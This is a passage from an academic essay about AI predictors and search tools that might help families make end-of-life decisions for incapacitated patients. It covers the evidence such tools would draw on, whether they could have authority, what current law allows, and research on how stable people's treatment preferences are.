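Marchegiani accepts that this openness has drawbacks. A search for Alice's views on life support could show her parents that she was having an affair, or reveal something a friend told her in confidence. A predictor's output might hint at such things but would not quote them. Marchegiani suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could read the results first. The lists may also leave a family undecided where a predictor would have given one answer. She regards that as an advantage when the evidence is mixed, but an exhausted son and daughter might disagree.

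### When the evidence is many weak clues

Marchegiani says the data either indicate what the patient preferred or do not. Her third version of Alice's story covers conflicting statements. But a person might also leave many small hints and no statement at all.

Suppose the father never wrote about life support. His emails show that he turned down a home help, cancelled a cruise when the company offered him a wheelchair, and left his son's spare room after four nights. He also complained about a nurse who had washed him, and gave up his choir when he could no longer get there alone. Each of these could have an innocent explanation. But if men who would refuse further ventilation are 1.5 times as likely to leave each clue as men who would accept it, each clue is some evidence that he would refuse.

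Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the combined effect. If the clues are independent, the odds multiply:

odds of refusal = starting odds × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5

| Clues | Odds of refusal, from even odds | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| One | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| Three | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
| Five | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |

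Each quotation alone raises the probability only to 60%, so none would settle the question by itself. A retriever might not find these emails, because none of them mentions life support. If it did, the son and daughter would still have to combine them by intuition. A good predictor would combine them for the family, so here it would be both necessary and helpful.

Adding up weak clues has some precedent. Battisti (2025), in *Decidere per i pazienti incapaci ai tempi dell'IA*, cites a study that predicted people's religion, politics and personality from their Facebook "likes", and another in which an algorithm used "likes" to judge some aspects of personality better than relatives and close friends did. But personality is easier to check than a treatment choice, and the algorithms could learn from many people whose answers the researchers already knew.

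The 88% depends heavily on the assumptions. "Independent" means that, among men who would make the same choice about the ventilator, a man who leaves one clue is no more likely to leave another. If he wrote all five emails in the same miserable month after his heart operation, they might reflect one low mood and deserve little more weight than one clue, which would put the probability near 60%. If only 30% of similar men would refuse, the starting probability would be lower, and five independent clues would raise it to 76%.

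The calculation also has to include evidence on the other side. If the father's choice of a risky operation favoured continuing treatment by 3 to 1, the 88% would fall to 72%. A fine-tuned language model does not set out its reasoning as a calculation like this, and it might count ten complaints about the same nurse as ten separate pieces of evidence.

### Do the clues express his values?

The figure of 1.5 has to come from data on how often other men who refuse ventilation, and other men who accept it, turn down home help. Marchegiani could therefore reply that adding up clues is still population prediction. In her example, a model might find that people who order Chinese food and watch horror films tend to refuse life support, and apply that to a patient who does both. Even if the pattern were real, it would have nothing to do with the patient's values.

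The father's refusal of home help seems different, because a wish for independence could explain both that refusal and a refusal of the ventilator. Sharadin suggests using only considerations that dispose this particular patient to want or not want the treatment. Relatives could often check whether a past choice meets this test by asking why he made it. If the daughter knew that her father turned down home help because it cost too much, his refusal would be much weaker evidence about the ventilator. No explanation of his takeaway orders would change their relevance to that decision.

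Under this test, facts such as age and marital status can count for more than a person's own words. Being a widower might lead the father to refuse, if he saw little point in going home to an empty house, while a phrase he picked up from television might reveal nothing about him.

Interpreting a plain statement also requires knowledge of other people. If a man writes that he would hate to be "hooked up to machines", his family will probably take him to mean permanently, not for three days after an operation, because that is what most people mean. So a prediction isn't disqualified just because it relies on such knowledge. It matters more whether the knowledge helps explain something the patient said or did, or replaces it.

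A program could make this easier to judge by listing each clue with its source and the weight it received. The son and daughter could remove the home help's clue and see how far the probability fell. The program would keep much of the retriever's openness while combining the clues, which people find hard to do. Researchers could compare relatives who see only quotations with relatives who also see the weighted total.

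### How a search can mislead

A retriever selects rather than predicts, but its selection may still misrepresent the person. The father made his remarks about the nursing home aloud, so unless he repeated them in writing, a search would miss the son's best evidence, while an email about the heart operation would support the daughter. People also write more about some topics than others, and more to some people than to others.

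Sorting the passages can bring back the guesswork that the retriever was designed to avoid. Marchegiani's sample lists Alice's registration as an organ donor as evidence that she may not have wanted life-sustaining treatment. It lists her remark to a new colleague that faith was a big part of who she was as evidence that she may have wanted it. Neither is about life support. Sorting them this way requires an assumption about what donors and religious people generally want, and many donors would want doctors to do everything possible to save them first.

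How the retriever presents passages also matters. Suppose Alice defended her church's teaching in 200 messages and doubted it in two. If the retriever showed two passages from each side, she would seem evenly divided. That could be helpful if the two doubting messages were the honest ones, but misleading if she wrote them on one bad night. Her family would need to see how many messages she wrote on each side and when.

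Vector search may not distinguish "I want to be kept alive" from "I do not want to be kept alive". The two statements are about the same subject and share most of their words, so their vectors may be close together. The language model that sorts the results then has to identify which wish each passage expresses.

The results also depend on the search terms. The son might search for "living in a nursing home" and the daughter for "seeing the grandchildren grow up", and both could find genuine quotations. A record of all the searches would at least show how they found them. Sharadin complains that developers could build a personalised predictor in several reasonable ways, each giving different predictions, with no principled way to choose between them. The same is true of a retriever, since someone has to decide which accounts to search and how many passages to show.

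Marchegiani acknowledges that a search can miss things and says that users should know this, but even with a warning they would not know what was missing. The person a selection is about is the best judge of whether it is fair. The father can no longer review a selection from his own messages, but researchers could ask people with capacity to review selections from theirs.

### Asking while the person can still answer

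Battisti argues that patients would have to actively help train a predictor, and that their effort would be better spent writing a sound, informed directive. He proposes "dynamic" directives supported by AI. Mertes similarly compares a directive to a "simple hammer" that would do the job more efficiently than a predictor.

Advocates of prediction can point out that few people write advance directives, and Battisti's own figures for Italy support this. The 6,096 municipalities that answered a survey held only 230,940 directives in total, although that was 52.5% more than in 2022. Earp and colleagues also cite a review by Morrison and colleagues that found no evidence that advance care planning influences decisions at the end of life or makes care more likely to match patients' goals.

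That is hard to reconcile with Starke and Jox's claim that advance care planning has amply proven its effectiveness. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Starke and Jox emphasise that planning helps surrogates judge more accurately. The dialysis trial, in which patient and surrogate talked together with a trained guide, offers some evidence for this. But even if a surrogate knows the patient's wishes better, the hospital may not act any differently.

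Sharadin would require people to have a directive before they could receive non-emergency care at public expense. This would make directives much more common, but it would also put pressure on the many older patients who would rather have someone else decide. Some of them would give any answer just to get treatment, such as a hip operation.

Funer and Hempeler prefer to remove common obstacles to planning ahead, and they match each with digital tools that might help. For instance, reminders in a patient's electronic record could prompt a doctor to raise the subject, and a shared database could make a directive available in an emergency. The DiAD app simulates living with different future disabilities, so that users can think about them before recording their wishes. One review they cite found that people liked web-based programmes and that the programmes improved knowledge, communication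 and documentation. Another found that American planning apps were still limited in quality and scope.

A predictor could also write a first draft for the person to correct, an idea that Earp and colleagues credit to Ballantyne and Style. Funer and Hempeler describe a similar use of population data, in which a program shows users what proportion of people like them would want resuscitation if the chance of leaving hospital alive were above 30%. Users can then consider whether they agree.

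Suppose a program had drafted the sentence "I would not want to live in a nursing home" for the father a year before his pneumonia. He might have added "unless my grandchildren could visit," which would have answered the question his heart operation left open. Marchegiani's dilemma has much less force here, because even a guess based entirely on other people can prompt the father to say what he thinks.

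In *Beyond presumed autonomy* (2025), the critical care doctors Diaz Milian and Bhattacharyya go further and propose a living will that works together with a personalised predictor. While they had capacity, people would consent to the predictor and check that the living will matched their values. Doctors could later consult it for guidance in real time. This asks people to approve much more than a written sentence. The father could read twenty of the predictor's answers and agree with them all, which would be good evidence that it represented his views on those questions accurately, but he would still not have seen its answer about the ventilator.

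Drafts carry their own risk because people may accept whatever is in front of them. Sharadin warns that a system rewarded only for accurate predictions has an incentive to make people's preferences easier to predict. If developers count every unedited sentence as a success, a persuasive draft will score as well as an accurate one. Funer and Hempeler also worry that AI tools could steer users towards particular choices, oversimplify difficult trade-offs or make up information. A tired man of 80 might sign a sentence that a model generated from other people's opinions, and his children would later read it as his own view.

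One precaution would be to ask for the person's own answer before showing them the draft. Researchers could also measure how much a draft influences people by giving similar people drafts that lean in opposite directions. If the signed directives lean the same way as the drafts, the signatures are weak evidence of what people wanted.

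## The case that a correct prediction still lacks authority

Suppose a machine that has passed every test predicts that the father would refuse further ventilation. Several philosophers and doctors would still deny that this entitles the machine to decide for him. Their objections concern authority, meaning the right to have one's decision followed, and better data would not remove most of them.

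### Making a choice and getting what one would have chosen

Even if a machine had correctly predicted that the father would agree to his heart operation, his surgeon would still have had to ask him. If the surgeon had operated without asking, the father would have received the treatment he wanted, but he would have had good reason to complain, because the decision was his to make.

In *It is not about autonomy*, Annoni (2024) argues that respecting autonomy takes more than delivering the "right" treatment. He also doubts that working out what a patient would have chosen can respect their autonomy once they can no longer make decisions. If it were enough for an unconscious patient, he argues, it should be enough for a conscious one too. A doctor could then secretly give a patient a placebo on the reasonable assumption that she would prefer it. Most people would say that this violated her autonomy,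 however well the doctor had judged her values.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, reply that the placebo is wrong because the doctor could have asked. Doctors should look first to the patient's current choice, then, if the patient cannot decide, to an advance directive, and then to the patient's values. They think respect for autonomy comes in degrees, and that following the father's values shows more respect for the autonomy he once had than relying on someone else's view of what is good for him. They add that medicine often proceeds without specific consent at the time. People writing directives cannot foresee every situation, people donate tissue for studies that no one has yet designed, and doctors treat unconscious patients in emergencies.

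This reply defeats the placebo argument, but the examples prove less than Earp and colleagues suggest. People who sign a directive or donate tissue have done something to authorise what happens later, and the patient's interests, rather than autonomy, may justify emergency treatment. The father has authorised nothing, so a correct prediction gives his children a very good reason to stop the ventilator, but not his instruction to do so.

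The same is true of his children's guesses. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* (Benzinger, Epping and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes autonomy as sovereignty (making one's own decisions) from autonomy as authenticity (having decisions fit one's preferences). Neither a predictor nor a surrogate helps the patient weigh the options and decide, so neither supports the patient's sovereignty. Annoni's argument therefore gives no reason to prefer the son's judgement to the machine's. Annoni does not oppose predictors, but would justify them on other grounds, such as honouring what was distinctive about the patient and easing the burden on relatives.

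The distinction is a bigger problem for predictors that aim at a patient's deeper values, as with the woman who feared needles. While she had capacity, her doctors would have had to accept her refusal of a drip, even though refusing fitted her values badly. Giving her a drip once she is unconscious may suit her, but it is hard to claim she authorised it when she would have said no.

Daus (2025), in *Personalized patient preference predictors, being-towards-death and human autonomy*, thinks autonomy is valuable partly because it lets people work out which of their preferences matter most and live by those. Drawing on Kierkegaard and Heidegger, he argues that facing death helps people do this. Death is certain, may come at any time and ends every project, so people who keep it in mind can better judge which projects and relationships are worth having. Someone writing a directive has to consider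 which activities they could not bear to lose, and a surrogate has to think about death on the patient's behalf. Daus worries that a predictor could replace this reflection with ticking a box on a consent form.

If the father had written a directive at 75, he might have realised that he cared more about his grandchildren than about living alone, and moved nearer to them. He never wrote one, so he would have missed that chance whether or not a machine predicted his wishes after he lost consciousness. Daus's worry applies mainly to people who set up a predictor in advance to avoid thinking about dying, and no one yet knows how many would do that. It is less persuasive about surrogates. The son and daughter might learn something important about their own lives by making the decision, but that would not justify giving their father treatment he would have refused.

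### Evidence about other people

Another objection concerns the kind of evidence behind a prediction. Sharadin (2018), in *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, compares population predictors with a puzzle from American law. A blue bus hits Jane's car. The Blue Bus Company operates 99% of the blue buses in her city, and the Red Bus Company the other 1%. A somewhat reliable eyewitness says the bus that hit her car belonged to Red Bus. In a civil case Jane only has to show that her claim is more likely true than not, and the 99% figure seems to meet that standard despite the witness. Yet most American courts would not find against Blue Bus, and legal scholars generally agree that even 999 buses in 1,000 would not be enough. They call such figures *naked statistical evidence* and want some evidence about this particular bus, such as a second witness.

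In Sharadin's medical version, a patient has written a directive refusing extensive palliative care in exactly her present condition. The hospital's ethics board has her doctors provide it anyway, because there is a 99.94% chance that someone with her characteristics would want it. No one proposes using predictors this way, but Sharadin asks what would be wrong with it. The patient cannot simply complain that she is not getting what she wants. People are sometimes mistaken about their own preferences, so if the percentage is high enough, the board is more likely to be right than her directive. And if she wrote the directive only to get the care she wanted, she has little reason to value it for its own sake.

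Many people would still feel that the board had wronged her. Sharadin leaves open whether this feeling reflects something important about autonomy or is a mistake that needs explaining away. He concludes that anyone who takes the problem seriously in court should also do so in hospital.

Philosophers of law often explain the bus puzzle by asking whether the evidence would have been different if the facts had been different. If a Red Bus driver had hit Jane, Blue Bus would still operate 99% of the blue buses. Similarly, if the father were the rare 81-year-old widower who wanted to stay on a ventilator, a population predictor would give the same output, because he would still be an 81-year-old widower. An email in which he called dependence unbearable would be better evidence, because he probably would not have written it if he hadn't minded depending on others.

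The objection applies only to machines that are imperfect, even if very accurate, but no one could build any other kind. A machine that was right about everyone would have to make different predictions for two men who wanted different things, so its predictions would have to depend on something about each man.

Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler (2022), in *Autonomy-based criticisms of the patient preference predictor*, defend population predictors against this objection and several others. Two differences between courts and hospitals support their position. First, a court takes money from a company that may have done nothing wrong. If courts went by market share, Blue Bus would pay for every unexplained accident and Red Bus for none, however badly its drivers drove. No one is accusing the father of anything. He would presumably want his doctors to give the treatment he would have chosen, so if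 statistics make that more likely, he has reason to want them used. Second, a court can dismiss a case when the evidence is poor, but the father's doctors have to decide what to do about the ventilator.

Sharadin's patient also has the complaint that the board overrode a decision she had made. This complaint doesn't depend on the use of statistics, since it would be just as strong if the board had relied on her sister's excellent intuition. The example is a good reason never to let a prediction override a valid directive, but a much weaker reason to ignore predictions about someone like the father, who left no directive.

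Some patients might still object to a model using particular facts about them. Earp and colleagues discuss O'Neil's suggestion that a prediction should rest only on information that the patient would consider relevant to forming their preferences, or at least would not reject. The father might accept a prediction based on his visits to the nursing home but resent one based on his income or race. Sharadin (2019), in *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions*, uses the term "scope" problem for the question of which facts a model may use. Developers could leave out the facts that people reject, but the predictions might then be less accurate.

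### When the patient is now content

Predictors are designed to estimate what patients would have chosen when they last had capacity. If a patient is awake and has changed since then, it is not obvious that what they would have chosen earlier should determine their treatment now.

The best-known example is Margo, a 54-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease. A medical student who visited her described her as one of the happiest people he had known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo, while she still had capacity, had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. Suppose she now has pneumonia that antibiotics would probably cure.

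Dworkin distinguished *experiential interests*, such as enjoying music or avoiding pain, from *critical interests*, which concern whether a person's life goes well by their own standards. Margo still has experiential interests, and the antibiotics would serve them. But when she signed the document, she judged that years of dementia would make her life as a whole worse. Dworkin thought autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own character and convictions. Margo can no longer do that, so under what he called *precedent autonomy*, respecting her autonomy means respecting the decision she made when she could.

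The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagreed in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She doubted that most people think about their lives as a whole, as Dworkin described, since many take life a day at a time. People who sign such documents may also know little about living with dementia, and Margo, unlike someone with capacity, cannot change hers after learning more. Dresser also pointed out that, on some theories of personal identity, severe memory loss may leave the earlier and later Margo with so little in common that the earlier one has no special right to decide. She wanted decisions to focus on Margo's present experience, which favours giving the antibiotics.

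Both positions are hard to accept in full. Dworkin's would let a contented woman die because of values she no longer recognises. Dresser's would often prevent people from making binding decisions about their own dementia, even if they had nursed a parent through it and knew what they were refusing. The underlying disagreement is about whether a person still has an interest in how their life goes as a whole once they can no longer think about it.

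*Respect for Autonomy and Dementia Care in Nursing Homes* suggests that the conflict is often less stark. If staff ask a resident with dementia what she would like for lunch and then provide it, they respect the autonomy she still has and improve her welfare. This approach doesn't help much with the choice of whether to give Margo antibiotics, because enjoying her days is not the same as deciding whether to prolong them.

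When patients change their minds, doctors usually follow the most recent preference. *An "ethics of strangers"?* gives the example of a new directive replacing an old one. There is good reason for this practice, since people who say they would never want to live "that way" would not always make the same decision in practice, as Rebecca Weintraub Brendel, director of Harvard Medical School's Center for Bioethics, says in Harvard Gazette's *Should AI be used in end of life medical decisions* (2025). But a person who replaces a directive normally has capacity when writing the new one, and Margo lacks capacity.

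A perfectly accurate predictor would not resolve this dispute. Doctors could learn from it what Margo would have chosen at 45 and what she would say today, but not which answer to follow. Advocates could ask people in advance how much weight to give their later contentment. Dresser could reply that this still lets the earlier Margo decide for the later one. Earp and colleagues do say that doctors should ask about a patient's present attitudes where they can, both as clues to earlier preferences and because those attitudes may matter in themselves.

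None of this affects the father while he is unconscious, because he has no present wishes that could conflict with his earlier ones. It would if he woke up confused but cheerful and kept asking for breakfast, because what he wanted now could conflict with what he wanted before.

### The family's part in the decision

In a Fox News opinion article, the neurosurgeon Anthony DiGiorgio and a colleague argue that a surrogate's job is to judge and decide, not just to "recite the patient's will". On this view, the father's children would lose something even if a machine predicted his choice correctly, because looking after him includes taking responsibility for the decision.

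Many patients want their relatives to be free to override their stated wishes. In *How Strictly Do Dialysis Patients Want Their Advance Directives Followed?* (1992), Sehgal and colleagues asked 150 patients whether they would want to continue dialysis if they developed advanced Alzheimer's disease, and then how much leeway their doctor and surrogate should have to override that answer if that was in their best interests.

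| Leeway to override the patient's own answer | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| A little | 19% |
| A lot | 11% |
| Complete | 31% |

In the study, 61% of patients would allow at least some leeway to depart from their own stated wishes, and presumably at least as much to depart from a machine's prediction. The study is old and covers only one treatment and one illness, but its result is consistent with the interviews with older hospital patients, most of whom would rather someone else decided.

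Advocates can answer that a wish for leeway is also a preference, and that a good predictor would report it. Suppose a predictor correctly reported that the father would refuse the ventilator but would want his children to have the last word. Following the whole prediction would mean letting them decide, even if they chose to continue treatment. If he were instead like the 39% who wanted no leeway, his children would have much less reason to depart from his predicted refusal. The survey is therefore an objection only to giving every prediction about treatment the final say, not to prediction itself.

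Using a predictor only as advice may not fully protect the family's role. In *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making*, Blumenthal-Barby, Fletcher and colleagues (2024) describe children who must decide whether their mother, who has been on a ventilator for almost a week, should have dialysis. They warn that people in that position may find it hard to resist a numerical answer. Earp and colleagues would let families decline to see the predictor's output unless the patient was known to want it used. But if a daughter wanted to see the prediction and a son did not, someone would have to decide whose wish to follow, and once the daughter had seen it, the son could hardly argue with her as if she hadn't.

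Patients seem willing to have a predictor involved in treatment decisions, but that does not mean they agree that it should decide. Refolo and colleagues describe a survey in which Wendler and colleagues asked 1,169 people whether they would want a predictor to be part of the process if a car accident left them unable to decide. 78.9% supported its use and 15.2% opposed it. Supporters thought it would make them more likely to receive the treatment they wanted, or would reduce the burden on their surrogate. However, respondents were judging an imagined tool.

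Some surrogates in the interview study feared that hospitals would use predictors to limit expensive treatment, or that predictors would be biased against minorities. Benzinger and colleagues sent questionnaires to 200 anaesthesiologists and 200 internists in Germany. Many who replied worried that AI would overlook what was individual about a patient or be unable to explain its output, though some thought it could be more objective and save time.

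### If the patient appoints the machine

The objections about authority look different if the patient chose the machine. *The Roboagents Are Coming!*, an essay in the Hastings Center Report, introduces the term "roboagents" for chatbots that people authorise to make medical decisions for them if they lose capacity. One version is a personal AI companion, which might draw on years of conversation with the patient. Another is a chatbot that has not been trained on the patient's values.

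People can already appoint a human agent who does not know them well, so choosing an untrained chatbot is less odd than it may seem. If the father had appointed a level-headed cousin whom he saw once a year, the cousin would not have had to prove that he could predict the father's wishes. The appointment would have given him the authority to decide, which even an accurate prediction lacks. Funer and Hempeler similarly distinguish predictions from preferences that patients have thought about and explicitly authorised others to use later.

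An informed appointment would therefore answer much of Annoni's objection, because the father would have chosen who should decide. He could also have agreed to the use of statistics about other people. His children might be disappointed that he had not chosen them, but they would know what he wanted their role to be. CBHD's *A New Online Tool for Creating an Advance Directive*, from an American bioethics centre, argues that when families disagree, relatives are more likely to defer to a decision-maker whom the patient authorised, and that they can ask the patient to explain the choice while there is still time.

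If Margo had appointed a machine before she became ill, the appointment would not settle what should happen to her. Dworkin would want the machine to follow her earlier convictions, while Dresser would want it to consider the woman she had become.

It might also be unclear what the father had agreed to. He could judge his cousin from decades of acquaintance, but he might never have seen a chatbot handle a decision about a ventilator. The company could replace the underlying model several times between the time he signed and the time he got pneumonia, so a program he had not appointed might make the decision. A document could require the hospital to use the version he had approved, but this would work only if the company still ran it.

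The appointment would also have to be voluntary. McFarland, in *AI-powered psychotherapy as a model for improving disclosure and substitute judgment*, cites evidence that patients are more willing to tell personal things to AI systems. A lonely man might sensibly choose a machine because he had told it things he never told his children. But the company that ran the machine would also have considerable influence over him, so it should not be the one to suggest the appointment.

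### Who would answer for a mistake

If the daughter decided to stop the ventilator, her brother could ask why, and a court could remove her if she was acting against their father's wishes. She would probably not have to pay damages for an honest mistake. California law, for example, protects health-care agents who decide in good faith. So people who call a human agent answerable mostly mean that she has to give reasons, can lose the role, and has to live with what she did.

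A chatbot can produce reasons, but removing it from the role would not punish it. Responsibility would have to fall on people, such as the developer who trained it, the hospital that installed it or the doctor who acted on its output, and each could blame the others. DiGiorgio and his colleague note that whoever runs such a system may have a financial interest in its answer. A system that favoured withdrawing treatment could save money for Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, while one that favoured continuing could earn money for a hospital. The immunity from damages given to a daughter who decides honestly would be a poor model for how to treat a company with such an interest.

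Earp and colleagues want hospital policies under which doctors and relatives remain responsible for treatment decisions. That would give the father's family someone to question. But people can fairly be held responsible only if they are free to reject the machine's answer, which would make the machine an adviser rather than an agent. A true roboagent would have authority that the doctor and the children could not simply override.

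Current law in at least two places does not allow a machine to act as a person's health-care agent. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires anyone who holds a lasting power of attorney for health and welfare to be an individual aged 18 or over. The Act lets a trust corporation, a type of company, act as attorney for property and financial affairs but not for health, so even non-human legal persons are excluded from health decisions. California's Probate Code likewise defines a health-care agent as an individual. Legislators wrote neither law with chatbots in mind, and other jurisdictions may differ. *The Roboagents Are Coming!* calls for the law to be clarified.

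The father could have come close to appointing a machine by naming his daughter as his attorney and writing that he wanted her to consult it. In England she would still have to decide in his best interests, taking account of his past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values. His note would be good evidence that the prediction mattered to him, and she could give it great weight. But she could not just pass the machine's answer on to the doctors, and if her brother asked why the ventilator was being switched off, she would have to explain the decision herself.

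## Whether there are settled values to learn

A prediction about the father can be correct only if there is something he would have chosen. His son and daughter both assume there is, and each has an opinion about what it was. But he may never have thought about ten days on a ventilator followed by life in a wheelchair, and people do not always have an answer ready for a question they have never considered.

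His values could be unknown to him in three ways. The first is that he might have a settled attitude he never put into words. For example, he might have spent thirty years disliking dependence on others and arranging his life to avoid it, without saying so or even noticing. A machine might be able to recover this value from what he wrote and did, much as an old friend might tell him something about himself that he at once recognised as true.

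He might instead have a clear opinion that is mistaken. When he came back from the nursing home saying he would rather be dead, he may have meant it, yet after three months in such a place he might have found life there well worth living. A machine could then try to predict either the opinion he held or how that life would actually have seemed to him, but an accurate prediction of one would be wrong about the other.

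Or he might have no opinion yet. If a doctor had asked him about ventilators a year ago, he might have based his answer on whatever came to mind, such as his friend, his grandchildren or the doctor's tone of voice. He might have answered differently on another day or if the question had been worded differently. Since he would have formed his answer only when asked, a machine would have no existing opinion to learn. At most, it could predict what he would have said if someone had asked him in a particular way.

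### How often wishes change

People with settled wishes should give the same answer when asked again. Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014), in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, reviewed 59 studies that followed people's wishes over time. Only 24 had enough data to show how many wishes stayed the same, and in 17 of those, more than 70% did. The reviewers could not calculate an average because the studies differed too much in their methods and definitions. Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, write that some research puts stable preferences at "only 70%", but most of the 24 studies in the 2014 review found a higher figure.

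Seriously ill people generally had steadier wishes than older people without a serious illness. People with more education and people who had done some advance care planning also tended to have steadier wishes, though planning may not have been the cause, since people with firm wishes may be more inclined to plan. Wishes to refuse a treatment were more stable than wishes to receive it. The father was fairly well at 80 and had done no advance care planning, so he resembled the people whose wishes changed more. If he had told his daughter then that he would accept a ventilator, she would have had less reason to rely on that answer a year later than on a refusal.

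A small Spanish study, *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment* (2013), gives a similar impression. Of 85 people aged 65 or over, 86% had the same preferences 18 months later. Illness and the death of a relative were linked to change, but a stay in hospital was not.

A more recent review, *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025), is much less reassuring. It covered 25 studies with 5,711 patients, and in ten of the studies at least half the patients changed their wishes. Among the better studies, the share who changed was about 7 percentage points higher for each additional round of questions.

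The two reviews conflict less than they seem to, because Murali and colleagues counted anyone who changed their answer even once. Suppose every patient has a usual answer and departs from it 10% of the time, at random. If researchers ask twice, 18% of patients will give two different answers. If they ask seven times, as often as any of the 25 studies did, 52% will have changed at least once. So a review could report that most patients changed their minds even if each gave their usual answer 90% of the time.

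Not every change was random, however. Murali and colleagues found that wishes shifted with patients' health, their mood and how well they understood their prognosis. A woman who wants every treatment until she learns that her cancer is incurable, and then asks for comfort, may be applying the same values to new facts. A predictor could in principle anticipate her new choice if it had learned her values, but not if it had learned only her earlier answers.

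### The same question, ten times

To separate wavering from changes in health, researchers need questions where nothing relevant changes between one answer and the next. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) described two patients to participants and asked which one should get the only kidney available. Some researchers also use this kind of question to train models of people's moral views. In the second and larger of two studies, the patients differed in features such as years of life gained, time on the waiting list and elderly dependants. Participants made 60 choices per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the order of the patients and their features shuffled to make the pairs harder to recognise.

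When one patient had a clear advantage, people gave their usual answer about 99% of the time. On the pairs that divided participants, they departed from their usual answer around 10–18% of the time. That rate is higher than it sounds, because even someone choosing by coin toss would depart from their usual answer no more than 50% of the time. Only 5 of the 52 people in the larger study were perfectly consistent on all six pairs.

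Carelessness does not seem to explain this. People took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice, and they wavered most when, judging by their other choices, the two patients had nearly equal claims. Boerstler and colleagues point out that some participants may have been indifferent, in which case choosing A on Monday and B on Tuesday would not mean their values had changed.

They also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, while models of two different people agreed on about 73%. This comparison probably makes people look a little less consistent than they are. Models of an invented participant who followed fixed rules without a single lapse still agreed only about 89% of the time across sessions. The models used to compare different people also drew on all of each person's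 sessions, so they had more data and less noise.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people over three to five sessions and found that answers changed about 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair. Some people took fewer features into account as they went along, while others seemed to vary at random. A model should perhaps follow a change that came from thinking the matter through, but it should ignore one that came from tiredness. It is often impossible to tell which happened from the choices alone.

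These participants were deciding about imaginary strangers and had nothing at stake. People may be more consistent about their own deaths, or less consistent because they have more to fear. But like these participants, they probably give firm answers to easy questions about treatment and waver on close ones, which are usually the ones families need help with.

### When the form changes the answer

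Steady answers would not prove that the values behind them existed before anyone asked. Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013) tested this with legally valid directives in *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals*. They recruited 132 outpatients with incurable lung cancer or other incurable chest diseases and randomly gave each patient one of three forms. The forms offered the same options, but one had a plan of care aimed at comfort already marked, one had a plan aimed at extending life marked, and one had nothing marked. Patients could change a marked choice by crossing it out and initialling another.

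Seven years later, *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020) reported a larger trial of the same kind, in which 264 seriously ill patients returned valid forms.

| Option already ticked on the form | Chose comfort, 2013 trial | Chose comfort, 2020 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 77% | 63.5% |
| None | 61% | 49.5% |
| Extending life | 43% | 37.5% |

Assuming no one rejects an option because it is pre-ticked, the patients in the 2013 figures fall into three groups. About 43% would choose comfort whichever box was ticked, 23% would not choose it on either form, and the remaining 34% would choose differently depending on the form. In the 2020 trial, this last group was 26%. So most patients had a preference strong enough to withstand a pre-ticked box, but a large minority did not.

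The percentages cover only patients who returned a completed form, and many did not. When Halpern and colleagues included everyone and counted a missing form as not choosing comfort, the shares choosing comfort were 50%, 47% and 31%. The effect also appears outside the United States. In *Structuring healthcare advance directives*, a study of Chinese patients with advanced cancer, 66.0% chose life extension when that option was already ticked on the form and 32.6% when comfort was.

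After the patients in the 2013 trial had returned their forms, a researcher telephoned to explain the experiment, read their choices back and offer to change them. Only 2 of 95 wanted to reconsider, and neither changed a treatment choice. Halpern and colleagues infer that many patients do not hold deep preferences about care at the end of life and are content for a form to guide them. The telephone call is weaker evidence for this than the trial itself, because by then the signed form was also a default, and patients kept their earlier choices if they did nothing.

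More charitably, those who followed the cross may have taken it as the hospital's advice. An older person who would rather leave such decisions to doctors could follow it for a settled reason. A machine should learn that this person trusts doctors, not that they prefer comfort.

The psychologist Paul Slovic had described the general phenomenon in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). Some of his evidence came from gambles. Many people choose an 8 in 9 chance of winning $4 over a 1 in 9 chance of winning $40. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, many of the same people ask more for the risky one. People pay more attention to the odds when choosing and to the size of the prize when pricing. Slovic concluded that people often construct a preference when asked, using whatever the question makes prominent, rather than recalling one they already have.

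People most often build preferences on the spot when a choice is rare and they get little chance to learn from the result. Whether to accept a ventilator is such a choice. The father might have said no to "Would you want a machine to breathe for you?" and yes, the same afternoon, to "Would you want to live to see your granddaughter's wedding?", because the first question would make him think of the tube and the second of the wedding. Some patients have no answer yet. *End-of-Life Care Preferences of Older Patients with Multimorbidity*, a review of research on older people with several illnesses, describes four studies in which 12–42% of patients did not prefer any particular life-sustaining treatment or had not yet formed a preference, because no one had explicitly discussed the alternatives with them.

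If the design of a form determines how a third of patients answer, a predictor trained on completed forms will partly learn the effect of that design. It could still score well on a test that used the same form.

### Whether broad goals are steadier

Defenders of prediction can reply that people may waver over feeding tubes and dialysis because they barely understand these technical treatments, while their broad goals, such as comfort, independence or more time with their family, stay the same. A machine could learn the goals and leave doctors to work out which treatments serve those goals.

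Some evidence supports this. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks after a sudden illness and asked them several times how important six aims were to them.

| Aim | Gave a stable rating of its importance |
|---|---|
| Being comfortable | 86% |
| Remaining independent | 86% |
| Supporting those close to them | 82% |
| Staying out of hospital | 81% |
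| Improving quality of life | 80% |
| Extending life | 61% |

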